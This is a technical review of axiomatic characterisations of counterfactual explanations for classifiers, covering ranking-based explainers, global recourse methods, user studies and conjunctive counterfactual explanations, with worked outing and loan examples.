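The theorem resembles a 1991 result by Katsuno and Mendelzon on belief revision, which studies how to change a body of beliefs after learning something that may contradict it. They proved that a revision method satisfies six postulates exactly when each body of beliefs has a ranking of possible situations such that the method adopts the highest-ranked ones in which the new information is true. They also called their rankings faithful, because the situations that fit the old beliefs rank above all others.

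Their theorem requires the same ranking for every new piece of information. Suppose someone learns A and settles on the highest-ranked situations where A is true, and B is also true in some of these. If the person had learned both A and B, they would have settled on exactly the ones where B is also true. Theorem 9 has no such requirement, because each query has its own ranking. A query includes the classifier, so even a small change to the classifier allows a completely new ranking.

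For example, suppose an explainer returns {hot} for x3, and the classifier then changes only for mild days with a climber, which now lead to the cinema instead of the mountain. The assignment x2 is no longer a credulous reason for x3, but the other four still are. Theorem 9 allows the explainer to switch from {hot} to x7, even though {hot} works as well as before. Similarly, a bank could retrain its model and give Alice different advice even though the old advice still holds.

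A further condition would prevent this. If a new classifier leaves an instance with only some of its old credulous reasons, including at least one that the explainer returned before, the explainer must return exactly the previously returned reasons that remain. For binary classifiers, an explainer covered by Theorem 9 meets this condition exactly when it uses a single ranking without gaps for each instance, whatever the classifier. One can recover the ranking by checking which of any two explanations the explainer returns on a classifier where only those two change the class.

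### The rankings behind existing methods

Most existing methods look for a small change that alters the decision. Amgoud and Cooper formalise "small" in three ways and show in Theorems 10 to 12 that each corresponds to a faithful ranking.

The first explainer selects class-changing explanations whose feature sets are minimal by inclusion, meaning that no other class-changing explanation uses a proper subset of the same features. These minimal feature sets are the contrastive explanations, which lack the new values that this explainer adds. For x3, the contrastive explanations {freezing} and {reading} become {hot} and {skiing}.

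Another explainer returns only the explanations with the fewest literals. This can be stricter than requiring inclusion-minimality, though the outing table has no example of it. Suppose a bank approves applicants who earn 35K or who have a guarantor and no other loan. An applicant with an income of 20K, another loan and no guarantor has two inclusion-minimal explanations. One is to earn 35K, and the other is to find a guarantor and pay off the loan. The explainer returns only the first, because it has one literal and the second has two.

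The third prefers the smallest distance between x and x↓E, using a distance measure chosen by the designer. In the table below, each step between freezing, mild and hot counts as 1, and any change of activity counts as 3. The table also includes a threshold version, which returns every credulous reason closer than a fixed limit, and a ranking by Lim and colleagues.

| Preference | x1 (hot, climbing) | x2 (mild, climbing) | x3 (freezing, reading) |
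|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest features by inclusion | {mild}, {freezing} | {hot}, {freezing}, {reading}, {skiing} | {hot}, {skiing} |
| Fewest literals | {mild}, {freezing} | {hot}, {freezing}, {reading}, {skiing} | {hot}, {skiing} |
| Smallest distance | {mild} | {hot}, {freezing} | {hot} |
| Distance below 2 | {mild} | {hot}, {freezing} | nothing |
| Fewest changes, then counterfactual power | {mild} | {freezing}, {skiing} | {skiing} |

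The first two rows correct the paper, which gives only {hot} and {reading} for x2 and only {hot} for x3. The missing explanations each change the class by changing one feature, so they meet the definition. The paper lists only the single literals that also satisfy Strong Validity, which neither explainer requires.

The distance-based definition needs a correction too. It requires x↓E to have another class and to be as close to x as possible, but it lets E include values that x already has. Overwriting x3 with {skiing} or with {freezing, skiing} gives the same instance, x4, at the same distance, so the definition returns both sets or neither, even though the second violates Novelty. With ten features, a single change would appear in 512 versions, one for each subset of the nine unchanged values. Adding the condition E ∩ x = ∅ removes the duplicates and makes Theorem 12 correct. The other two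 explainers don't need this condition, because dropping a value that x already has always gives a shorter explanation with the same effect.

The threshold version needs the same addition, and it can also violate Success. For x3, the nearest instance of another class is at distance 2, so a search for anything closer than 2 finds nothing. No fixed limit on the number of changes guarantees an answer for every classifier. If a bank approves only applicants who answer yes to every question, an applicant who answered no throughout must change every answer, however long the form is. The threshold explainer belongs to the cSuf family, but no faithful ranking can represent it, because a ranking always has a top option to return and the threshold explainer sometimes returns nothing.

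Lewis's account of counterfactuals looks at the closest instances however far away they are, so it matches the smallest-distance version better than the threshold version, which is the one Amgoud and Cooper connect it with. *Counterfactual Explanations Under Model Multiplicity and Their Use in Computational Argumentation* (2025) uses a threshold, so it treats whether a counterfactual exists as a problem to solve for each input.

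Lim and colleagues start with the counterfactual examples that need the fewest changes, then break ties by *counterfactual power* to favour an example that could serve many nearby cases. The power of an example b for an input a is the number of instances that have a different class from b and are at least as close to b as a is. In samples of 1,000 instances from 12 datasets, this method usually left a single best example for more than 80% of the instances.

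On the outing table, however, counterfactual power favours fragile explanations. For x3, the alternatives are x6, the hot day with a reader, and x4, the freezing day with a skier. All four of x4's neighbours (the instances that differ from it in one feature) have another class, compared with two of x6's, so the ranking selects x4 and the explanation is {skiing}. But three of x4's four neighbours are cinema days, so most small departures from x4 bring back the original decision. For x2, the ranking selects {freezing} and {skiing}, which cancel each other out if someone makes both changes. The many neighbours of other classes that make an example reusable also place it near a boundary.

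### A method's aim and its algorithm

Amgoud and Cooper place the method of Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, DiCE and several others under the smallest-distance definition. This describes what such a method aims for, but its algorithm may return something else. *Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?* (2026) gives the usual optimisation problem:

x* = argmin over x′ of [ L_pred(f(x′), y_desired) + λ · dist(x, x′) ]

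Here f(x′) is the model's score for a candidate x′, L_pred is a penalty for missing the desired class, and λ controls how much the distance matters. The penalty is only one term in the sum, so a candidate that fails to change the class can still have the lowest total if it is closer to the original input.

Suppose Alice's bank approves applications that score at least 0.5. The penalty is the squared gap between the score and 1, and λ is 0.01 per $1,000 of extra income.

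| Income | Score | Decision | Penalty | Distance term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20K (now) | 0.30 | refused | 0.490 | 0 | 0.490 |
| 30K | 0.48 | refused | 0.270 | 0.10 | 0.370 |
| 35K | 0.52 | approved | 0.230 | 0.15 | 0.380 |

30K has the lowest total, but the bank would still refuse her at that value. The output satisfies Novelty but violates Weak Validity, so it is not a credulous reason. The lowest total moves to 35K if λ is halved and to 20K if it is tripled, in which case the explanation is empty.

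Lowering λ until the decision changes solves the problem in this example. With many features, however, the search can also get stuck, and tests of existing methods have found some outputs that did not change the class. Checking the class before returning an answer restores Weak Validity, but if no candidate passes, the method has to return nothing, which violates Success. The 2026 recourse study strictly required a class change in this way, and its methods found a valid counterfactual for every input.

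A search can also stop at an instance that changes the class but is not the closest one to do so. The smallest-distance explainer would not return this instance, but the output still fits the cSuf family. This wider family therefore better describes what these methods do in practice, provided that they check the class.

*CEL* (Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) benchmarks 14 methods, ten of which explain individual inputs. Some of the ten use models of the data to keep the altered input realistic, so by design they may not return the closest instance. One, CEARM, is for models that predict a number, which the axioms do not cover. The benchmark counts a counterfactual as valid only if it reaches a chosen target class, while Weak Validity accepts any class other than the original. For x3 with the mountain as the target, {hot} would fail the benchmark's test and {skiing} would pass. Requiring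 a target class never makes an explainer violate Success by itself, because a classifier assigns every class to at least one instance.

### One explanation for many people

A bank's auditor may want a short summary of what would change the decision for all refused applicants. *Beyond Individualized Recourse* (Rawal and Lakkaraju, 2020) introduced AReS, which produces such summaries as sets of rules. Each rule has an outer condition that selects a subgroup, an inner condition on the features to change, and the new values for those features. An example is "if the applicant is male, then if the salary is below $50K, make it above $50K".

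In the outing table, someone who wants to avoid the cinema could try the rule "if the friend likes reading, change it to skiing". The rule applies to two of the four cinema days, x3 and x8, but works only for x3. AReS counts the inputs a rule applies to and the inputs for which it fails. It balances these counts against the difficulty of the changes and the number and length of the rules, so it requires neither Success nor Weak Validity.

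Adding the outer condition "if it is freezing" removes the failure. The outer condition and the new value then form {freezing, skiing}, a global sufficient reason against the cinema. More generally, suppose a rule states exact values and its two conditions concern different features. If its new values avoid the unwanted class for every possible input that meets both conditions, including inputs that already avoid it, then the outer condition and new values together are a global sufficient reason. AReS has a weaker requirement, because it tests rules only on the affected people in a dataset and allows some failures.

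The axioms also explain why it is hard to find a single explanation that works for everyone. Writing a fixed set of values E into the input changes the decision for every refused applicant exactly when E is a global sufficient reason against refusal, meaning that no refused application contains E. If a refused application already contained E, writing E into it would change nothing. If none does, any application is approved once E is written into it.

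The bank that approves only applicants who earn 35K and have no other loan refuses five of the six possible applications. "Earn 35K" would reverse two of these refusals, but only "earn 35K and have no other loan" would reverse all five.

*GLOBE-CE* (Ley, Mishra and Magazzeni, 2023) avoids this problem by letting the size of the change vary. It finds one direction in which to move all the inputs, then computes how far each has to go. Two applicants might both need a higher income, one by $5K and the other by $15K. For categorical features, Ley and colleagues prove that moving further in a direction adds rules of the form "if A or B, then C", with a single new value for each feature. In a credit dataset, setting the account status to one particular value changed the decision for 81.2% of the inputs. Adding rules for telephone and employment raised this to 93.9%.

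Whenever GLOBE-CE changes an input's class, the new values form a credulous reason for that input, but the method does not always succeed. Across four datasets and three kinds of model, a single GLOBE-CE direction changed the decision for 58% to 100% of the inputs, compared with 1.7% to 85% for AReS.

Ley and colleagues attribute the moderate results to models that offer no way to change the decision within the cost limit they set. A cost limit is a threshold, so it can cause a method to violate Success, but it does not explain every gap in their results. For one model on the German Credit dataset, a single direction worked for 95% of the inputs, while a set of three directions worked for only 83%. At least part of the 17% shortfall must therefore come from the choice of directions.

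Later methods also accept incomplete results. *GLANCE* (2024) gives a group a few shared actions. With eight actions, several versions of the method reached an effectiveness of roughly 80% to 100% on five datasets. *COMRECGC* (2025) explains classifiers of graphs, such as molecules, and measures coverage. With ten explanations, one of the methods it compares covered 8.7% to 32% of the inputs.

These papers define "coverage" differently. For Rawal and Lakkaraju, a rule covers everyone who meets its conditions, even if it fails for some of them. For Ley and colleagues, an input counts as covered only if its prediction changes. COMRECGC's measure counts an input graph if one of the listed counterfactual graphs is close enough to it. The rule about reading and skiing covers two cinema days by the first definition but one by the second.

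Correct rules can still mislead an auditor who does not know how many people each rule applies to. In a small study, Ley and colleagues showed 16 machine learning practitioners summaries of a model whose refusals were harder for men to reverse. Seven of the eight who saw AReS rules thought there was a bias, but none described it correctly. Seven of the eight who saw GLOBE-CE summaries, which include the share of inputs each rule applies to, described it correctly.

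These methods are counterexamples to Amgoud and Cooper's claim that Amgoud and Ben-Naim's 2022 paper is "the only notable contribution" on global counterfactuals to date. AReS appeared two years before that paper, and Ley and colleagues list several other methods from 2019 to 2022. Amgoud and Cooper cite one of these, which builds trees of shared recourse actions, but only for properties of explanations. Their claim is more defensible if limited to exact statements about a whole class. AReS and GLOBE-CE summarise what works for many inputs, whereas a global sufficient reason must hold for every input that contains it.

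### Choosing within a family

Researchers have proposed many other properties of good counterfactuals, which Amgoud and Cooper treat as ways of selecting explanations within a family. Whether an explainer still satisfies Success depends on how it uses a property to select explanations.

An explainer can enforce *actionability* by deleting every explanation that changes something people cannot change, such as their age or the weather. If it deletes those that change the temperature, the six days that are not hot still have an explanation, because changing the activity alone can change the decision. The three hot days have none, because every hot day is a beach day. In general, an actionable explanation exists for x exactly when some instance of another class agrees with x on every feature that people cannot change.

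The alternative is to rank actionable explanations above the others without deleting any. This keeps Success, and by Theorem 9 the explainer still returns only credulous reasons. On hot days it would return something like {mild}, which is true but which nobody can act on. Lim and colleagues point out that such an explanation may still clarify why the decision was made. A designer who wants only advice has to delete such explanations and accept that some people will get no answer.

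Keeping features fixed can leave some inputs without a counterfactual, depending on the model and the data. The 2026 recourse study kept protected features fixed and still found a counterfactual for every input.

Actionability can also be a matter of degree. Rawal and Lakkaraju ask experts which of two features is harder to change and convert the answers into costs with the Bradley–Terry model. If βᵢ and βⱼ are the costs of features i and j, the probability that an expert judges i harder to change is

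pᵢⱼ = e^βᵢ / (e^βᵢ + e^βⱼ).

If experts consider income harder to change than the number of bank accounts in 80% of comparisons, income's cost is higher by ln 4, or about 1.4. An explainer can use such costs in its ranking without losing Success. Ley and colleagues object that fixed costs ignore differences between people. Raising income may be much harder for one applicant than for another.

Furman and colleagues measure *plausibility*, or resemblance to real data, by how likely the altered input is under a statistical model of the data. As with actionability, ranking counterfactuals by likelihood preserves Success, but requiring a minimum likelihood may leave the explainer with nothing to return.

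Amgoud and Cooper report a definition of *fair* explanations as those that do not refer to protected features such as gender. Deleting unfair explanations may be sensible when the aim is advice, but an auditor looking for bias needs them.

*Diversity* concerns several explanations together, and one fixed ranking of individual explanations cannot produce it. For x2, a method that returns two explanations might choose {hot} and {reading} because they change different features. Theorem 9 covers this choice because the three-tier construction puts both at the top, but that ranking is derived from the choice and does not explain it. Suppose the classifier changes so that every mild day leads to the mountain. Of the two explanations, only {hot} still works, so a single ranking for x2 would return {hot} alone. A method that always returns two explanations would add one it had previously passed over.

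*Stability* requires similar inputs to get similar explanations, so it concerns more than one query. An explainer that prefers the fewest literals returns {hot} and {skiing} for x3, but {hot} and {climbing} for x8. Returning only {hot} for both would be more stable. Theorem 9 allows both explainers, because the rankings for x3 and x8 are independent.

Amgoud and Cooper use "robustness" as another name for stability, but it can also mean that an explanation works for more than one model. In an example from the 2025 paper on model multiplicity, three equally accurate models all refuse a loan. Asking for less than £10,000 would change the decision of one model, while a repayment period of over ten years would change the decision of all three. Both options alter one feature, so the number of changes doesn't distinguish them, but the longer repayment period is safer advice if the bank might switch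 models. Requiring a counterfactual to work for all the models can again violate Success, since the paper shows that there may be a counterfactual within the distance limit for some of the models but none that works for all of them.

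## How do the five families compare, and which tells a person what they need to know?

Explanations from gNec and sNec list current values that must change, while those from gSuf, sSuf and cSuf list values that would lead to a different decision. The table shows which axioms the largest explainer in each family satisfies.

| Axiom | gNec | sNec | gSuf | sSuf | cSuf |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | no | no | yes | no | yes |
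| Non-Triviality | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Equivalence | yes | no | yes | no | no |
| Feasibility | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Coreness | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Sceptical Validity | yes | yes | vacuously | vacuously | vacuously |
| Novelty | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| Strong Validity | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| Weak Validity | no | no | yes | yes | yes |

"Vacuously" marks the cases where Sceptical Validity has nothing to test.

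A smaller member of a family returns only some of these explanations. It keeps every "yes" in its column except possibly those for Success and Equivalence. It can also turn any "no" into a "yes", except for Success. In twelve cases, however, only the explainer that always returns nothing does so: Novelty, Strong Validity and Weak Validity for each of the two necessary families, and Feasibility and Coreness for each of the three sufficient ones.

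Amgoud and Cooper's table has a separate column for smaller members, where the Coreness entries for sSuf and cSuf do not account for the explainer that returns nothing. Their proof that sSuf violates Equivalence is also flawed, because it compares two instances from different classes, but the claim is correct. For example, x3 and x8 are both cinema days, but sSuf returns x2 (mild, climbing) for x3 but not for x8, because x8 is already mild.

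### Identifying an explainer from its outputs

Before classifying an unknown explainer, one has to decide whether to read its outputs as lists of changes or as complete inputs. Suppose a method returns the freezing day with a skier (x4) as a counterfactual for the freezing day with a reader (x3). The output is {skiing}, a credulous sufficient reason, if it lists only the changes, but {freezing, skiing}, a global sufficient reason, if it is a complete input. Which reading applies should be clear from the method's documentation.

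One can then test each explanation E against the input x:

1. If E is empty, the explainer belongs to none of the five families.
2. If x contains every value in E, replace all of those values in every possible way and keep the rest of x. If the class always changes, E fits sNec. If every instance of the class also contains E, it fits gNec as well.
3. If x contains none of the values in E, write E into x. If the class changes, E fits cSuf. If no instance containing E has the class of x, it fits sSuf and gSuf as well.
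4. If E mixes old and new values, only gSuf is possible. E fits if no instance containing it has the class of x.

An explainer belongs to a family only if its output for every query fits that family. Suppose an explainer returns {skiing} for x3 and {freezing, skiing} for x5, the freezing day with a climber. The first output fits only cSuf and the second fits only gSuf, so the explainer belongs to no family, although both outputs satisfy Weak Validity. Proving membership requires an argument about how the method works, because no number of sample outputs is enough.

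### Are necessary reasons easier on people?

Amgoud and Cooper compare the five types by whether explanations always exist, how compactly they convey information, how long they are, how many there are, and how well they discriminate between instances or classes. They start from cognitive science research suggesting that people prefer short explanations, and conclude that necessary reasons, when they exist, "seem more compatible with human preferences than sufficient reasons". They did not run a user study, so the conclusion rests on these five comparisons.

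The best argument for necessary reasons is that they are more compact than sufficient ones. For the hot day with a climber (x1), the necessary reason "if it had not been hot" covers both mild and freezing weather, while sufficient reasons have to list the two separately. If temperature had ten values, one necessary reason would replace nine sufficient ones.

The argument from the number of explanations is weaker. Amgoud and Cooper point out that x1 has one global necessary reason but eight global sufficient ones, but six of those eight just add an activity to {mild} or {freezing}. In the table below, the first number is the total number of explanations, and the number in brackets excludes those that contain a shorter one of the same type.

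| Explainer | x1: beach | x2: mountain | x3: cinema |
|---|---|---|---|
| gNec | 1 (1) | 0 | 0 |
| sNec | 2 (1) | 2 (2) | 0 |
| gSuf | 8 (2) | 9 (4) | 6 (3) |
| sSuf | 6 (2) | 5 (2) | 4 (2) |
| cSuf | 6 (2) | 7 (4) | 5 (3) |

Without the redundant explanations, the comparison for x1 is one against two.

Necessary reasons have no advantage in length either. If a literal is core to a class, any other value of the same feature rules the class out by itself. So whenever a global necessary reason exists, a global sufficient reason with one literal exists too. Similarly, if E is a sceptical necessary reason, replacing every value in E with a different one gives a credulous sufficient reason of the same length, so the shortest credulous sufficient reason is never longer than the shortest sceptical necessary reason.

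Amgoud and Cooper object that a credulous reason may fail to discriminate between decisions, because it can also occur in instances with the original decision. For example, {freezing} is a credulous reason against the mountain for x2, but the freezing day with a skier is also a mountain day. A similar objection applies to necessary reasons. {mild} is a sceptical necessary reason for x2, but two of the three mild days lead to the cinema, so mild weather does not single out the mountain. Only global and sceptical sufficient reasons are guaranteed not to occur in any instance of the class in question.

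Amgoud and Cooper concede that necessary reasons do not always exist, but reply that credulous reasons may be missing too if the explainer can only mention features that people can change. However, necessary reasons are missing in a very common situation. Suppose every feature on a loan form has at least three values, ordered from worse to better, and a worse value never turns a refusal into an approval. If the bank refuses Alice and she does not have the worst value for any feature, she could replace any set of her values with worse ones and still be refused. She therefore has no necessary reason of either type, however close she is to approval.

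The comparisons of length in *Axiomatic* matter less if people do not always want the shortest explanation. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) cites a study by Zemla and colleagues in which people preferred explanations of everyday phenomena that combined several causes.

### What experiments with users have found

The experiment closest to Amgoud and Cooper's question compares telling people what to change with telling them which new values to adopt. Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach*, asked participants to act as career counsellors for students whose internship applications had failed. Each student had zero to five stars in each of four skills. Participants chose up to four courses, each adding one star, to get the student accepted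 as soon as possible.

They saw one of two kinds of feedback with each application. A counterfactual gave the star ratings of a similar application that would have succeeded. "Reason codes" listed the three most important skills in order, without target ratings. The researchers also varied the course timetable, which the explanation method did not take into account. In some cases the suggested courses fitted into two semesters, and in others they took three, although a different selection would have taken two.

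| Result (100 participants) | Counterfactuals | Reason codes |
|---|---|---|
| Successful reapplications | 78.5% | 77.2% |
| Average semesters, suggestion fits timetable | 2.00 | 2.08 |
| Average semesters, suggestion fits badly | 2.90 | 2.47 |
| Participants who preferred this format | 74% | 26% |

The difference in success was not significant, but both differences in time were. Most participants followed the counterfactual closely, even when this delayed the student. In another experiment with 102 participants, two counterfactuals led to more successful applications than reason codes did, but still led to longer delays when the timetable was unfavourable.

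These results give Amgoud and Cooper some support, since people planned better around an unforeseen constraint when the explanation left the new values open. But the participants' preferences count against their view, because three quarters wanted the explicit numbers. However, reason codes are not necessary reasons. Every rejected student needed at least three more stars, so raising one rating by one star never changed the decision, and no single rating was a sceptical necessary reason.

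Several experiments compare counterfactual explanations with causal ones. Like a necessary reason, a causal explanation such as "the bank refused you because your income is 20K" names the current value, but it doesn't imply that every other value would change the decision. In *Features of Explainability* (2022), Warren and colleagues had participants learn how a simulated system judged whether drivers were over the alcohol limit. Participants first saw its decisions with explanations, for example that a driver weighing 75kg would have been under the limit at 80kg. They then predicted its decisions on new cases without help. Upadhyay and colleagues report that these predictions were better after counterfactuals than after no explanation, but not better than after causal explanations.

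Celar and Byrne used the same kind of task in the four experiments of *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions*. Upadhyay and colleagues report that counterfactuals improved the accuracy of participants' own decisions more than causal explanations did in these experiments. Neither result suggests that people do better with the current value than with a new one.

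The two forms can also differ only in wording. *From Facts to Foils* (2025) compared them in a smart-home study with 17 participants, and this happened in one scene, where nobody could change any of the relevant conditions.

Other studies suggest that people benefit when an explanation covers more than one altered input. In *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions*, VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) showed 252 participants explanations of refused loans. Some saw a single point, with one value for each feature, while others saw a region, with a range for each feature and a guarantee that every application within the ranges would succeed. Participants then answered twelve questions, such as whether the system would approve a new application. Those who saw regions averaged 9.24 correct answers, and those who saw points averaged 5.46.

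Regions contain more information than single points, so some advantage is unsurprising. But the participants' comments show how people misread single points. Of the 125 who saw single points, 45 said they judged applications by how close they were to the point, although nothing guarantees that a nearby application will succeed. A credulous reason could be misread in the same way, because it guarantees the outcome for only one altered input.

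Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) provide weaker evidence in *Improving understanding and trust in AI*. They asked 236 people to estimate house prices with an AI model's help, and gave each person either no explanation, feature importance scores, single-point counterfactuals or intervals. Only the interval group estimated prices significantly better than the group with no explanation. The study found no significant differences between the explanation types, although Röber and colleagues call intervals superior. Intervals also didn't help people predict the model's estimates for new houses.

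Most other comparisons are between explanations of a single type. VanNostrand and colleagues cite an experiment by Kuhl and colleagues in which people learned an abstract game faster from the closest counterfactuals than from ones chosen for plausibility. Closeness and plausibility are both ways of choosing among credulous reasons. In the pilot study for *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025), the counterfactuals 20 participants preferred matched those chosen for closeness in only 63.81% of cases. A model of how people weigh different changes, developed after a second study with 41 participants in credit scenarios, predicted their preferences with 84.37% accuracy. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026), participants rated 85 counterfactuals, each shown as a table with the changed values highlighted.

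Counterfactuals can also confuse people. In the loan study reported in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), participants who saw counterfactuals understood the information about the AI less well than those who saw its output without an explanation.

None of these experiments compares Amgoud and Cooper's five types, so their conclusion about human preferences remains untested. A direct test would need decisions that can be explained in both forms, such as the beach decision for x1. One group could read "if it had not been hot" and another "if it had been mild" and "if it had been freezing", and both could then predict the decisions in new cases. Both groups would have the same information, so any difference in their predictions would come from the form of the explanation.

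### A different class or the desired one?

All five types guarantee only that the decision would have been different, but people who ask for an explanation usually have a particular outcome in mind. *Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) describes counterfactual explanations as saying how the world would have to differ "for a desirable outcome to occur". VanNostrand and colleagues likewise start from the question "Why P rather than Q?", where Q is the outcome the person wanted.

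With two classes, avoiding a refusal is the same as getting an approval. The two can differ if the bank can also approve a smaller loan or send the application to a human reviewer. Likewise, if the friend in x3 wants to go to the mountain, {hot} is a correct explanation under each of the three sufficient types, but it leads to the beach.

One can solve this by adding a desired class c to the query and replacing "the class differs from that of x" with "the class is c" in the validity axioms. The representation theorems for sufficient reasons still hold, with the same proofs, and the largest explainers in the gSuf and cSuf families still answer every query.

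Necessary reasons are harder to adapt to a desired class, because every possible replacement must lead to that class. Seven of the nine outings have a sceptical necessary reason, but only x2, x4 and x6 have one whose replacements all lead to the same class. That class is the cinema each time, so the friend can't use a necessary reason to find out what to change to get the beach or the mountain as the result.

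Even when the desired class is clear, a person may need to know which values to keep, as Alice does if a second loan would make her lose the approval. Global sufficient reasons can include such values, while credulous ones leave them out. VanNostrand and colleagues tested similar knowledge by asking participants which small change to an approved application would most likely bring back the refusal. Those who had seen guaranteed regions did better on these questions too.

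## Can a small change guarantee the new decision beyond one input?

Credulous reasons always exist and are often short, but each guarantees the new decision for only one altered input. Sceptical sufficient reasons guarantee it for every input that contains them, but they may not exist. For example, Alice earns 20K and has no other loan, and her bank requires an income of 35K and no other loan. She has the credulous reason {(income, 35K)} but no sceptical one.

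One remedy is to tell Alice what to keep as well as what to change. "Earn 35K and keep everything else the same" is safe but unhelpful if the form has sixty entries, because most of them may not matter. Ignatiev and colleagues have a method for finding the entries that do matter, and they call the result a *conjunctive counterfactual explanation*.

### What to change and what to keep

A conjunctive counterfactual explanation for an instance x has three parts:

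- a set of features to change
- a *witness*, which is an instance of another class that differs from x on exactly those features and so supplies their new values
- a *support*, which is a set of features that keep the values they have in x

Every instance that has both the new values and the supporting values must have a different class from x, whatever values its other features take. The set of features to change must also be minimal, meaning that changing the class takes all of them and no proper subset would be enough. For Alice, the feature to change is her income, the witness is her application with an income of 35K, and the support is that she has no other loan.

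In Amgoud and Cooper's terms, the new values and the supporting values together form a global sufficient reason. Removing the values that x already has leaves only the new values, which form a credulous sufficient reason. If there are no supporting values, the new values rule out the class of x by themselves, so they are also a sceptical sufficient reason.

The new values satisfy Novelty and Weak Validity. Adding the support to them gives a set that satisfies Strong Validity but violates Novelty. This is consistent with the theorem that Success, Novelty and Strong Validity are incompatible, because no single set has to satisfy all three.

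The definition sets no limit on the size of the support, so the support can always include every unchanged feature. The guarantee then covers only the witness. Ignatiev and colleagues use this case to prove that the sets of features to change are exactly the contrastive explanations. Every query therefore has a conjunctive explanation, and the guarantee never requires an extra change.

The guarantee may not extend beyond one input. For example, if a classifier depends only on whether the number of yeses is odd or even, flipping any free feature could undo the change, so the support has to contain all the unchanged features.

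### How the algorithm finds the support

The algorithm first finds a contrastive explanation for x and then an abductive explanation for the witness. An abductive explanation is a minimal set of features whose values guarantee an input's class. The algorithm needs one for the witness because the aim is to guarantee the new decision, and one for x would instead explain why the bank refused Alice.

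1. Start with all the features in the set to change, and take any instance of another class as the witness.
2. Go through the features one at a time. For each, ask whether the class could still change if this feature also kept its value from x. If so, remove the feature from the set and take an instance that shows this as the new witness.
3. Note the class of the final witness.
4. Go through the features outside the set one at a time. For each, ask whether the witness's class would still be guaranteed if this feature were free too. If so, free it.
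5. Return the set to change, the witness, and the features from step 4 that are not free, which are the support.

Each question concerns a whole set of inputs, so checking a few sample predictions isn't enough. A logical or numerical solver has to work on an exact encoding of the model.

Ignatiev and colleagues illustrate this with three features, f1, f2 and f3, that can each be 0 or 1. The class is 1 if f3 is 1 or if f1 and f2 are both 1, and 0 otherwise. The instance to explain is (1, 0, 0), which is in class 0.

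Suppose step 2 takes the features in the order f1, f2, f3. The class can still change after f1 is fixed at 1 and then f2 at 0, because (1, 0, 1) is in class 1. It can't change if f3 is fixed at 0 too, so f3 is the feature to change. Step 4 then frees both f1 and f2, because every instance with f3 = 1 is in class 1.

If step 2 takes f3 before f2, it removes f3 instead and ends with f2 as the feature to change. The witness is (1, 1, 0). Step 4 can't free f1, because (0, 1, 0) is in class 0, but it can free f3.

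| | Set f3 to 1 | Set f2 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Witness | (1, 0, 1) | (1, 1, 0) |
| Support | none | f1 = 1 |
| Inputs covered | all four with f3 = 1 | (1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1) |
| Type of the new value alone | sceptical and credulous | credulous only |

Both explanations change one feature, but setting f3 to 1 is the safer advice because it gives the new decision whatever values the other two take. Which explanation the algorithm returns depends on the order of the features, not on which is safer.

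People can also learn from a support how they could lose the new decision. Marques-Silva states that a feature belongs to some abductive explanation of an input exactly when it belongs to some contrastive explanation of that input. Each supporting feature therefore belongs to a contrastive explanation of the witness, so changing it, perhaps together with others, can undo the new decision. In the example, setting f1 to 0 returns (1, 1, 0) to class 0.

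### Why the algorithm is correct

Step 2 yields a minimal set because keeping more features fixed can only make a change of class harder. If the algorithm finds that a feature has to change, that feature still has to change after the algorithm fixes others.

Step 4 tests only the unchanged features, which is safe because every abductive explanation of the witness contains all the changed ones. Suppose instead that a set A of features guaranteed the witness's class but left out a changed feature, say Alice's income. Copying the witness's values for the features in A into Alice's original application would then give it the witness's class. But her income would keep its old value, so the new application would differ from the original on only some of the features that step 2 selected. Fewer changes would then have been enough, which contradicts the minimality of the set selected in step 2.

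The abductive explanation therefore consists of the changed features and some unchanged ones. The witness has the same values as x on the unchanged features, so Alice only needs to keep those values.

Ignatiev and colleagues state a weaker version of this result, that *some* abductive explanation of the witness contains all the changed features, but their argument proves it for every one. They also state that no abductive explanation of the witness is contained in the set of changed features. This proposition needs a small correction, because for f3 the two sets are equal. It is true if "contained in" means "a proper subset of".

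### The support depends on three choices

One choice is the order in which step 4 tests the features, which can change the support. Suppose a different bank approves applicants who earn 35K and have either a guarantor or no other loan. An applicant who earns 20K, has a guarantor and has no other loan needs only a higher income. Either "keep your guarantor" or "don't take out another loan" is enough as the support, and the algorithm returns whichever feature it tests last. Neither support contains an unnecessary feature, but in general one such support can be much longer than another.

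The choice of witness also matters, because several instances may differ from x on the same features. If a model assigns each class a score, a witness whose new class scores only slightly above the others may need a long support to guarantee that class. Ignatiev and colleagues therefore include an optional step that searches for a witness whose new class has a larger lead, without changing any additional features.

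With more than two classes, the algorithm guarantees more than the definition requires, because its support preserves the witness's class and not just a class different from that of x. For the hot day with a climber, changing the weather to mild leads to the mountain. The algorithm returns climbing as the support, because a mild day with a reader would lead to the cinema. But if the aim is only to avoid the beach, {mild} is enough without any support. The algorithm finds this shorter support if step 4 checks only whether the class still differs from that of x. It can still skip the changed features, by the same argument as before.

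### The closest-world reading

Philosophers have long disagreed about which possible worlds matter to the truth of "if A were true, C would be true". The strict analysis requires C to be true in every possible world where A is true, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The closest-world analysis of Lewis and Robert Stalnaker requires C to be true only in the closest of those worlds.

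The two analyses differ on whether adding a condition to the antecedent can make a true conditional false. Only the strict analysis rules this out. In the encyclopedia's example, "if I were an Olympic athlete, I would win the race" can be true even though I would lose if I were an Olympic athlete with a broken leg.

If we treat instances as possible worlds, global sufficient reasons correspond to the strict analysis of conditionals and credulous reasons to the closest-world analysis. On the closest-world analysis, "If f2 had been 1, the class would have been 1" is true of (1, 0, 0), because the closest instance with f2 = 1 is (1, 1, 0), which has class 1. Adding "and f1 had been 0" to the antecedent makes the conditional false. For any set E of new values, the closest instance that contains E is x↓E, so the conditional with E as its antecedent is true exactly when E is a credulous reason.

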